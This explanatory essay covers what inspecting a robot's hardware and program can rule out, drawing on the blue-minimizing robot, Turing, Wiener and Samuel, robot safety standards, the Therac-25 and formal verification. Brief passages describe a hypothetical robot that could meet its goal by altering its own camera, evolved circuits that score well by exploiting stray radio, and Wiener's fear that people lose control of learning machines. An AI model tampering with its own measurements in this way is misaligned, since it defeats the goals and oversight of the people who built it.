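# What inspecting a robot's hardware and software can rule out

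## What it means to rule out a behaviour by inspection

Inspection means drawing conclusions about a robot from its design, parts and program rather than from watching it run. One purpose of inspection is to establish an exclusion, which is a claim that a robot will never perform a stated behaviour, given stated assumptions. For example, an exclusion might state that a factory arm will never reach past the edge of its bench, or that a delivery cart will never drive off with its lid open. The assumptions matter because the arm can reach other places if someone unbolts it from the floor and moves it. Mechanical engineers establish exclusions by studying robots' bodies, and computer scientists by studying their programs. Lawyers and philosophers rely on exclusions when they ask who is responsible for what a robot does and who may use one.

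The essayist Scott Alexander invented a robot simple enough to inspect in full. It appears in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and it carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program comes to a few lines:

```
repeat forever:
    move forward a set distance
    sweep the camera
    if an area of the image is bluer than the threshold:
        stop
        fire the laser at that area
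```

Someone who watched the robot would soon conclude that it destroys blue objects, and might guess at a purpose. Alexander suggests that the purpose might be to burn away cancer cells that surgeons have marked with blue dye, or to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. After settling on a goal, the watcher would predict that the robot will never waste shots on a hologram while the hologram's projector is in view, let a stranger tamper with its camera, or fire at something yellow.

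All three predictions fail. Alexander puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and does so again every time it returns. He then imagines putting a lens over the camera that makes blue register as yellow and yellow as blue. The robot does not resist the lens or adjust for it afterwards, so it now shoots at yellow things.

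Anyone who read the program could have known all this in advance. The watcher expected the robot to trace an image to its source, defend the camera and correct for a lens, but the program has no instructions for any of these, so the robot will never do them.

This holds even when Alexander gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module and teaches it what a hologram projector is. The module may fully understand the mistake, but the robot keeps shooting at the hologram because only the blue threshold triggers the laser. An inspector would not need to study the module, only to establish that nothing leads from it to the laser or the wheels.

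### The sense-plan-act cycle

Most robots run a loop like this, which engineers call the sense-plan-act cycle. The robot reads its sensors, its controller turns the readings into commands, and motors or other devices carry out the commands. The blue robot's controller is a handful of written rules, but other robots have trained controllers, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, give the cycle a mathematical form. (Their name for the middle step is computing, not planning.) On each pass the robot takes in a situation *s*, meaning one signal from a finite set on each of its input ports, and puts out a response *b*, one signal on each output port. The response may be *nil*, which stands for doing nothing. Each pass may use only a limited number of instructions, so the robot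 always responds within a bounded time. Left running, it produces an endless stream of pairs:

(*s*₀, *b*₀) (*s*₁, *b*₁) (*s*₂, *b*₂) …

Each new situation depends on the surroundings and on what the robot has done so far. A blue vase that the robot has just destroyed will not be in the next image.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define a robot's behaviour as *L*<sub>R</sub>, the set of all streams that robot *R* can generate over every sequence of situations it can encounter. They represent a property *P* as *L*<sub>P</sub>, the set of streams that satisfy it. The robot satisfies *P* when *L*<sub>R</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>P</sub>, meaning that it cannot generate any stream outside *L*<sub>P</sub>. An exclusion is a claim of this form in which *L*<sub>P</sub> contains every stream where the stated behaviour never occurs. The claim is false if the robot can generate even one stream where the behaviour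 does occur, even if the circumstances that would produce it are rare and nobody has met them yet. The claim also depends on assumptions about which situations the robot can encounter. For example, an inspector who assumes that the blue robot stays indoors leaves out every sequence of images with a blue sky in it.

### Three grounds for saying "it will not"

The claim that a robot will not do something can rest on very different kinds of support. Suppose the owner of the blue robot says that it will not hurt her cat. She may mean that it cannot, because its laser is too weak to singe fur. She may mean that no path through its program would make it fire at the cat, because only blue triggers a shot and the cat is ginger. Or she may mean that the robot and the cat have shared a flat for a year and nothing has happened.

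A limit in the robot's body holds whatever program runs, so it survives a bad software update or an intruder who rewrites the code. It stops holding when a part breaks or someone fits a stronger one. A limit in the program holds in every situation the program covers, including ones nobody thought of, but only while that program is running. A clean record covers only the situations that came up. If the cat never wore a blue collar during the year, the record doesn't show what the robot would do if it wore one.

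In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves like the first but runs a different program. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and counts the existence of blue cells as bad. Another commenter pointed out that this robot could do equally well by altering its camera to register less blue, unless some term in its program required the grid to match reality. The original program has no such grid, predictions or values. If the two robots responded alike to every possible sequence of situations, the same behaviours could be ruled out for both. But an observer sees only the sequences that occur, and could watch the robots behave identically for a year without learning what the second might do to its camera.

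Conclusions from a robot's clean record are inductions, and Turing (1950) thought people were careless with inductions about machines. He wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that reliable results require evidence from a very large part of space and time. Without it, we may reason like English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as designed, but its output is false under the meaning people attach to it. He noted that the "abstract machines" philosophers like to discuss never malfunction, by definition. The six lines above describe an abstract machine, so they rule out behaviour in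 the physical robot only as long as no short circuit fires the laser. The inverting lens produces an error of conclusion, because the robot runs its program exactly and its shot is an error only to someone who takes it to mean "this is blue".

### Stating an exclusion and checking it

A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that someone requires or forbids, such as "The laser never fires unless some area of the current image exceeds the blue threshold". A glance at the six-line program confirms this specification, because the only command to fire runs only when that condition is met. "The robot is harmless" is too vague for anyone to check against the code.

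This specification is about images, but people usually care about objects, and getting from one to the other takes assumptions. The inspector can rule out the robot ever firing at the projector by assuming that the projector stays grey, that the camera reports colours correctly and that the processor runs the program as written. The lens makes the assumption about the camera false, so any exclusion about real colours that relied on it is no longer justified. The specification about images still holds with the lens in place, but it can no longer be used to rule out the robot firing at someone dressed in yellow.

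That specification is also a safety property, a requirement that something never happens. A finite stretch of behaviour can show that a robot has broken a safety property. In this case, one shot at an image without any blue would be enough. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for instance that the robot eventually moves on after every shot. However long the robot has stood still after firing, a watcher cannot say that it has broken this requirement, because it may still move. Someone who reads the program can tell that the robot will move on, given working motors and a clear floor, because nothing in the loop makes it wait after a shot.

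Many requirements that sound like liveness properties are safety properties in practice, because people attach a deadline. For example, "the robot moves on within ten seconds of a shot" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected with a stopwatch. Most exclusions that people want also concern safety properties, because the behaviour they fear is an event such as a shot or a collision. An exception is "it will never get stuck for good", which is a liveness property even though it excludes something.

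Methods of checking also differ in the mistakes they allow. A sound method never approves a robot that breaks the specification, though it may reject some that meet it. For example, if the specification is that a robot never fires its laser, a crude method is to search the program for the command to fire and approve the robot only if the command is absent. This method is sound if there is no other route to the laser. But it would reject a robot programmed to fire only when its camera's blue reading reaches 300, even though the scale stops at 255 and the robot can therefore never fire. A tester who watches for a hundred hours and approves any robot that has not fired risks the more dangerous mistake of approving one that breaks the specification. A robot that met nothing blue in those hours could pass the test and then fire at the first visitor in a blue coat.

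Even a method that rejects every robot is sound, so the usefulness of a sound method depends on how many acceptable robots it passes. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm for a very wide class of properties can be sound, always reach a verdict and pass every acceptable robot.

### Reading the program and watching the replies

Ruling out a behaviour can be easy even when forecasting what the robot will do is hopeless. Whether the blue robot will fire within the next minute depends on who walks in and what they are wearing, which an inspector cannot learn by studying the program. The inspector does not need to know this to determine whether the robot will ever fire at an image without blue, because the answer is the same for every such image. In the notation above, a forecaster has to know the coming situation *s* and work out the *b* that goes with it.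 To rule out a response, an inspector has to show that it goes with no *s*, whatever came before. One feature of the program, such as a condition in front of the only command to fire, may be enough to show this for every situation at once.

Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Someone who read the program could work out its replies, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. He was arguing against people who thought that if laws governed human behaviour, observers could be sure of finding them. The program followed fixed laws, and he did not believe that observation would reveal them in any reasonable time, "say a thousand years".

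At one reply every two seconds, a watcher could see only about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, while there are roughly ten million billion sixteen-figure numbers to try. To predict the rest, the watcher would need a pattern that held beyond the replies already seen. Turing defied anyone to find such a pattern, but he did not prove that nobody could.

Someone who has the program can work out any reply by following the instructions with pencil and paper. They can also rule out some behaviours without working out any replies. For example, Turing describes his program as never answering with anything except a sixteen-figure number and never taking longer than two seconds. Someone who only watches the machine might guess both limits, but would need the program to establish them.

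A person can have a program and still not know all its consequences. Turing made this point in answer to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in an 1842 memoir that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. One variant of her objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he worked out what to expect from them hastily and carelessly. He thought the objection rested on the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind, a fallacy he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

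Turing's answer also applies to exclusions. The behaviours a program rules out are consequences of the program, and a programmer can write it without knowing what they are. Someone has to work them out. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* allows for machines that work although the engineers who built them cannot describe how, and for those machines there is little to start from in working out what is ruled out.

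### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Ten years later *Science* carried an exchange on the same question. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). He thought people found this belief comforting because they inferred from it that they could step in and change a machine's course at any time.

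Wiener accepted that people may well be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose elements of behaviour they would never understand. But he worried that they might understand too late. Machines work far faster than people do, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He thought the power to switch a machine off was not enough either. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

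Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). He described the simplest game-playing machine as one that assigns numerical weights to quantities such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, scores each legal move, and plays the one with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would best have matched the games that ended in a win, and continues playing with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machines played markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control of them.

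Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied in the issue of 16 September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and puts out only what someone put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

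Samuel held to this view for the rest of the argument. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported for *Fortune* that Samuel's checkers program now beat him consistently. Samuel had given it one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes and another for improving how it judged positions. He insisted that a person could know every technique it used. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

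Samuel was right about the program's rules. Learning changed the weights and added to the stock of remembered positions, but no number of games would have given the program new kinds of move or factors that were not on its list. Wiener himself conceded that the "repertory of factors" might be rigid. He was right about time, however, because a person who needs years to follow the analysis behind a move cannot object to it before the machine makes it. Samuel's own explanation of his defeats supports Wiener on this point.

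Neither Samuel's principle nor Wiener's helps determine which behaviours a given machine will never show. Samuel's holds for every program, including the one that shoots at yellow things through an inverting lens, so it can't distinguish programs that do a certain thing from those that never will. Wiener's is about understanding a machine's whole course of action in time to intervene, and ruling out one behaviour may require far less understanding than that. Anyone who had read the checkers program could know before switching it on that it would never make an illegal move, because it scored only legal ones. It was harder to know whether it would ever give away a king for nothing, because that depended on the weights it had reached after its 10 or 20 hours of play. Someone would have had to read off those weights and work out what they implied.

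## What a robot's body rules out

An inspector with a robot's drawings but none of its code can still work out its maximum reach, speed and pushing force, and which differences its sensors can detect. These limits hold whatever program the robot runs.

### Reach, speed, force and stored energy

Take an arm that moves in a flat plane above a bench. Its first link runs 0.4 m from shoulder to elbow, and its second runs 0.3 m from elbow to tip. If the elbow bends by an angle θ away from straight, the cosine rule gives the distance *r* from the shoulder to the tip:

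*r*² = 0.4² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × cos θ

A straight arm (θ = 0°) gives *r* = 0.7 m and a fully folded one (θ = 180°) gives *r* = 0.1 m. The cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the tip can only reach points between 0.1 m and 0.7 m from the base. An inspector can therefore rule out the tip pressing a switch 0.8 m away. The inner limit applies only to the tip. The first link sweeps through the area inside that limit, so a finger 5 cm from the base is not safe.

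If the arm is mounted on a wheeled base, inspection can no longer rule out its reaching the switch, because the robot can drive up to it. Some limits may remain. If the arm moves in a vertical plane and its shoulder is 0.5 m above the floor, the tip never rises above 1.2 m, as long as the floor is flat and has no ramps.

The motors and gears limit speed. If neither joint can turn faster than 1 radian per second, the tip's top speed is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 m/s, reached when the arm is straight and both joints turn the same way. Kinetic energy, ½*mv*², grows with the square of speed, so a moving mass of 5 kg carries about 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s and 10 joules at 2 m/s.

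The force of the impact depends on what the arm hits. Suppose it hits a body part that cannot move away and compresses like a spring with a stiffness *k* of 50 newtons per millimetre. If the spring absorbs all the energy, the peak force is *v*√(*mk*), or 125 newtons at the lower speed and 1,000 newtons at the higher one.

An arm can also hurt someone while barely moving, by pressing them against a wall. The steady force it can apply at a given point is the motor's torque divided by that point's distance from the joint. A shoulder motor with a maximum torque of 35 newton-metres can push with 50 newtons at the tip of the straight arm, but with 350 newtons at a point on the first link 0.1 m from the shoulder. The inspector therefore has to find the posture and the point on the arm that produce the most force, and that point may be far from the tip.

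Some energy stays in the robot after someone switches it off. A compressed spring, a tank of air or a raised arm can still release it, so an inspector cannot treat an unplugged robot as harmless.

### What the sensors can register

A robot's controller can respond only to its sensors' signals. If two surroundings produce the same signals after the same history, no program can make the robot respond to the difference. A robot without a microphone, for example, cannot overhear a conversation and repeat it. It also cannot obey a shouted "stop", so a missing sensor can also rule out behavior that people want.

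What a robot can detect depends on the range of its sensors as well as on which sensors it has. If a force sensor measures only up to 100 newtons, it gives the same reading for a push of 100 newtons as for one of 1,000. The controller may stop the arm at that reading, but it cannot respond differently to the harder push.

### From measurements to requirements

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets requirements for several of these quantities in ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, which it revised in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper or tool, the workpieces and the surrounding cell.

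The new Part 1 divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the conditions for Class I, citing the final draft. The arm's moving parts must have a mass of 10 kg or less, and the arm must be incapable of moving the tool's reference point faster than 250 mm/s or pressing with more than 50 newtons. These limits apply to the arm's maximum capability "without being limited by robot or safety functions", so a powerful arm whose software holds it to 250 mm/s is still a Class II robot. At the Class I limits, a 10 kg mass moving at 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy.

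The 50-newton limit is based on a University of Mainz study of when pressure begins to hurt, and is below the onset of pain for every area of the body in the study. A force of 50 newtons on 0.5 cm² of skin produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the onset of pain. Ferraro and colleagues noticed that the standard mentions a contact area of 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another, and suggested that ISO clarify this.

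Class I robots have weaker bodies, so the standard allows them less dependable safety functions, meaning the parts of the control system that stop the robot or hold it within limits. Engineers grade these functions from performance level *a* up to level *e*. Class II robots need level *d*, but Class I robots need only level *b*, which a single unmonitored channel can reach.

If the base moves, its mass counts towards the 10 kg, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most moving robots to fall into Class II. The base's speed also adds to the arm's, so an arm that swings at 0.25 m/s on a cart driving at 1 m/s can hit someone at 1.25 m/s. Manufacturers now have to explain how to apply the arm's speed limit when the whole base is moving, which Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* calls "a head scratcher".

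The institute for occupational safety of Germany's statutory accident insurers developed requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots, as DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes, and ISO adopted them in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The 2016 text of that specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, has an annex that sets limits for two kinds of contact with people. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part and keeps pressing. Transient contact is a brief knock from which the body part can recoil.

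ISO has since moved most of the requirements in ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 of ISO 10218, which has its own annex of limits for the two kinds of contact. That annex and the one in ISO/TS 15066 are both informative, meaning they give guidance rather than binding requirements. The main text of Part 2 has clauses on limiting power and force and on checking the biomechanical limits. ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to Part 2.

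To apply the limits, an engineer works out which contacts could happen in the workplace and sets the robot's speed and force to keep each one below them. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, notes that force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) gives methods for measuring both. The result depends on the tool and the workpiece, so the 2025 standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". Under ISO's rules, engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

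### Humanoid robots and the F.02 lawsuit

ISO 10218 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover humanoid robots in homes. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the US robotics company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him for warning that its humanoid robots could fracture a skull.

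According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the complaint alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced forces more than double those needed to break an adult skull. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News gives the depth of the gash as three-quarters of an inch, but Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, gives it as a quarter of an inch. Figure AI calls the allegations false and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The complaint's allegations are one party's claims in a lawsuit, so they are weak evidence about the F.02's strength.

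If the claims are right, the F.02's body alone does not rule out a fractured skull. The controller, or something that overrides it, would have to do that. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* describes the next model, the Figure 03, as having foam-padded limbs. Foam spreads a blow over more skin and lowers its peak force by stopping it more gradually, but it does much less against a steady squeeze.

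The F.02 also shows that a robot's body may allow many actions its owners have never seen it perform. Figure AI retired the model in September 2026, after using it at a BMW plant and for household chores. *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes how the company then trained a new controller in simulation so that the robots could jump into a bucket of molten steel at a Finnish foundry. Someone who had only watched F.02s at work would have had little reason to expect them to jump.

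### Mechanical stops, interlocks and lines of code

Suppose the elbow of the two-link arm must never bend past 90°, so that the tip stays at least 0.5 m from the shoulder. A programmer could add a line of code that stops the motor at 90°. That line works only if the angle sensor reads correctly, the processor reaches the line in time, no other part of the program drives the motor, and nobody installs a version without it. A steel block in the path of the joint works if it can withstand the motor's force.

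A hard-wired interlock is a circuit that cuts the power unless a switch detects some condition. It depends on the switch and the wiring, but not on the program. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits on motion.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of replacing interlocks with code. It is not usually called a robot, but it had sensors, a computer and a motorised turntable. Leveson's *Medical Devices* recounts how the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

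The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current, because the beam passed through a flattening filter that absorbed most of its output. The turntable moved the filter into the beam for X-rays and scanning magnets into place for electrons. The most important thing to rule out was the machine firing the strong beam without the filter in place.

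The Therac-20, an earlier model, enforced this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25, where software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, went back to correct it and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. Her patient was supposed to receive 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, based on later simulations. He died of complications from the overdose five months later.

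The ion chambers that measured the dose saturated under so dense a beam and indicated a low dose. The display showed 6 units out of the 202 that the operator had requested. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. Nobody was hurt, and nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. The two machines differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence that a hardware limit can protect people from a programming error nobody knows about.

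AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors, and it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification, that the computer would select the wrong energy. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and Leveson thinks that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. After the Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Leveson and Turner warn that in complex software "there will always be another bug". AECL eventually recalled the machines and added hardware safeguards.

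### Tables that link parts to behaviours

AECL's analysis covered the hardware but not the code that directed it. A capability analysis table is one way to compare the two. Edwards, McGuire and Redfield developed the method at the US Naval Research Laboratory for people who inherit a poorly documented robot (*Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables*, 2020).

The user first identifies the robot's core behaviours, which are the things it should do reliably, such as driving, cleaning and charging for a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Each row of the table is an output and each column an input, which may come from a sensor, the software or a person. The cells give the condition that each input has to meet and the behaviour it belongs to. For an early Roomba, the row for driving amounts to this:

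battery has charge ∧ warning light off ∧ velocity available ∧ previous state was charging ⟹ wheels move

Separate tables break a behaviour down further. For example, driving is split into turning, going forward and reversing, and the reversing row requires the cliff sensor to detect a drop.

Edwards and colleagues tried the method on a quadrotor drone they had inherited. Its repository had built up over more than ten years and held 147 launch files and 37,036 lines of code, not all of which controlled the drone. The drone had more than 20 hardware parts. They reduced this to two tables with 11 core behaviours, 13 inputs, 12 outputs and 70 pairs of conditions and behaviours.

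After take-off, the drone occasionally drifted towards the ceiling, and in one test a safety pilot had to take over at about 23 seconds. The users found that every condition for flying listed in the main table was met, so they turned to the more detailed table. There they traced the fault to hovering, which required a default altitude. When nobody had set one and no velocity commands arrived, the drone drifted upwards. Once they fixed this, it hovered correctly.

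The tables made the fault easier to find, but they would need more work before an inspector could use them to rule anything out. The Roomba formula means that if the conditions hold, the wheels move. To rule out movement with the warning light on, an inspector needs the reverse, that the wheels move *only* if the conditions hold. Edwards and colleagues tell readers to treat the conditions as necessary, but they acknowledge that the table can be wrong, since a person fills it in. The drone moved even though a condition for hovering had failed. To establish the reverse claim, someone would have to check the code and wiring for other routes to the motors.

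### Where reading the body goes wrong

A robot's effective dimensions change when it picks something up. If the two-link arm grips a 0.3 m rod in line with its second link, that link is effectively 0.6 m long, and the end of the rod can reach points between 0.2 m and 1 m from the base. The arm can then reach the switch at 0.8 m with the rod, and it could also throw the rod at the switch.

Tools also change the effect of a given force. Part 1 excludes the tool at the end of the arm from its definition of a robot, and the payload from its definition of the arm's mass. If a Class I arm holds a blade that touches the skin over 0.01 cm², its 50 newtons produce a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, fifty times the pressure in the calculation for bare contact.

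Gravity can add energy that the motors never supplied. A 5 kg part raised by 1 m stores about 49 joules, roughly 300 times its kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s. If a brake lets go and the part falls freely, it lands at about 4.4 m/s, even if the motor can only turn slowly. Cutting the power does not prevent this fall, and it may make a two-legged robot topple.

Parts also wear out and break. A stop can shear off, a switch can stick, and a hardware fault can change a running program. After a Therac-25 overdosed a patient in Hamilton, AECL assumed a microswitch on the turntable had failed briefly, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It fixed the switch arrangement and claimed safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. Leveson suggests this figure may have come from combining the typical failure probability of a microswitch, 10⁻⁵, with those of other interlocks. Two such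 switches would both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures were independent, but a shared cable or a single flood could disable both.

Finally, parts can do things that nobody designed them for. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. He used ten transistors on a board whose switches could connect them in many ways. A genetic algorithm tested switch settings on the real board, scored the output and bred new settings from the best ones. Networks of transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

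Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some high-scoring circuits were not oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals stayed steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. An inspector with the parts list would have found no aerial or receiver, and could easily have concluded that the circuit would never respond to radio.

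Other circuits relied on things that were not on the board. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell had trouble working out how the successful circuits functioned. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation did not oscillate even though it included the stray capacitance they expected.

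These circuits came from a search without the usual design restrictions. Engineers normally insulate the parts of a circuit from each other and use digital components that settle quickly at high or low, so an ordinary robot is much less likely to end up with a hidden radio. Even so, a missing part is a weaker reason to rule something out than a length or a mass. The switch settings could not make Layzell's board heavier, but some of them made it sensitive to signals that none of its parts was included to detect. To rule out a response to radio, an inspector would have to shield the circuit or test it near a transmitter.

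## What reading the control program can prove

If a robot's body can drive into a wall, its controller has to stop it in time. An inspector can try to prove that the controller always will by using formal verification, mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. The inspector models the robot and its surroundings, writes the specification in logic, and looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. The proof is complete once the inspector has shown that the condition is an invariant and that it implies the specification.

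### Stopping before a wall

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for wheeled robots that steer around obstacles. In their model the controller makes a decision, the robot moves according to the laws of motion for up to *e* seconds, and the controller decides again. The robot's maximum acceleration is *A*, and its brakes slow it by at least *b*. At each decision the controller may brake fully, stay put if the robot has already stopped, or choose a curve and accelerate along it. It may accelerate only if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies this condition, where *v* is the current speed:

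*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Ae*²/2 + *ev*)

The obstacles do not move, and the specification is that *d* always stays above zero.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the robot is heading straight for a wall when the controller decides to accelerate. The controller may not get another chance to act for *e* seconds. By then the robot has covered *ev* + *Ae*²/2 and reached a speed of *v* + *Ae*. Braking from any speed *u* takes *u*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *u*/2, so it covers *u*²/(2*b*). The robot therefore needs more room than

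*ev* + *Ae*²/2 + (*v* + *Ae*)²/(2*b*)

Multiplying out the last term gives *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b*)(*Ae*²/2 + *ev*). Adding the distance covered while accelerating gives the right-hand side of the condition.

If *v* = 1 m/s, *b* = 2 m/s², *A* = 1 m/s² and *e* = 0.1 s, braking from the current speed takes 0.25 m. The robot covers 0.105 m before the next decision, and the speed it gains in that time adds 0.0525 m to its braking distance. The total is about 0.41 m, so the controller may accelerate towards a wall 0.45 m away but has to brake if the wall is 0.40 m away.

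The specification cannot serve as its own invariant. A robot that is 1 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it will, whatever the controller does. Mitsch and colleagues use a stronger condition, *d* > *v*²/(2*b*), which means that the robot always has room to brake. This implies the specification, because *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative. Each decision open to the controller preserves it:

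- **Braking.** After *t* seconds the robot has covered *vt* − *bt*²/2, and its braking distance has shrunk by exactly the same amount. If *d* was larger than the braking distance before, it still is.
- **Staying put.** Neither the distance nor the speed changes.
- **Accelerating.** The condition leaves room for a full cycle of acceleration followed by braking, so the robot has room to brake when the cycle ends and at every moment before that.

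The robot therefore never touches the wall, no matter how many decisions the controller makes or in what order. The invariant must also hold at the start. A stopped robot satisfies it unless the robot is already touching an obstacle, and the starting condition printed in the article does not exclude that case.

Mitsch and colleagues did the proof in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with physical motion. They used letters rather than numbers for the acceleration, braking and cycle time, so the result holds for every robot that fits the model. They also allowed the robot to follow any curve within a limit on how fast it can turn. An engineer can replace the route-planning software without a new proof, as long as the robot still brakes whenever the condition fails.

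The condition is stricter than necessary. To simplify the arithmetic, it uses only the larger of the distances to an obstacle along two perpendicular axes. An obstacle 0.35 m ahead and 0.35 m to the side is 0.49 m away but counts as 0.35 m away, so the robot in the example has to brake. The condition also takes no account of where a curved path leads. A robot circling at 4 m/s with a one-second cycle might go twice round a circle 2 m in circumference, never more than 0.64 m from where it started, yet the condition requires at least 4 m of clearance. Mitsch and colleagues proved a refined version that also allows a curved path if the obstacle is far enough from it.

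A controller that never moved the robot would also satisfy the specification. To show that their conditions let the robot do its job, Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties, including that a robot obeying them can reach waypoints and get through intersections.

### Moving obstacles and wet floors

If obstacles can move, no controller can guarantee that *d* stays above zero, because something may run into the robot while it is parked in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property called passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. They assume only that no obstacle moves faster than some speed *V*.

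The robot needs up to *e* + (*v* + *Ae*)/*b* seconds to stop, counting the cycle in which it accelerates. An obstacle could approach at speed *V* for all of that time, so the condition gains a term:

*V* × (*e* + (*v* + *Ae*)/*b*)

The robot in the example has a stopping time of 0.65 s. If the obstacle is another robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, the extra term is 0.975 m and the required distance rises from 0.41 m to 1.38 m. The invariant also changes to allow for how far the obstacle could travel while the robot brakes.

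A passively safe robot can still stop suddenly in front of something that has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave the obstacle room to stop as well. This adds *τV* + *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) to the required distance, where *τ* is the obstacle's longest reaction time and *b*ₒ its weakest braking. If the obstacle is another robot that takes up to 0.5 s to react and brakes at 3 m/s² or more, the required distance is about 2.5 m. The proof shows only that the other robot can stop in time. If the other robot doesn't stop, Mitsch and colleagues consider the collision its fault.

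They also cover robots that cannot see in every direction. Such a robot has to be able to stop within the area it can see, because an obstacle may be just beyond that area, but it is not responsible for anything that hits it from outside.

All these proofs are about the model, and formal verification cannot show whether the model is realistic. Suppose a wet floor cuts the example robot's braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². The robot accelerates towards a wall 0.41 m away, as the condition permits, but it now needs 0.71 m to stop and hits the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to robots that brake at *b* or harder. An engineer could set *b* to the weakest braking on any floor the robot will use, or add a runtime monitor to detect when the robot departs from the model.

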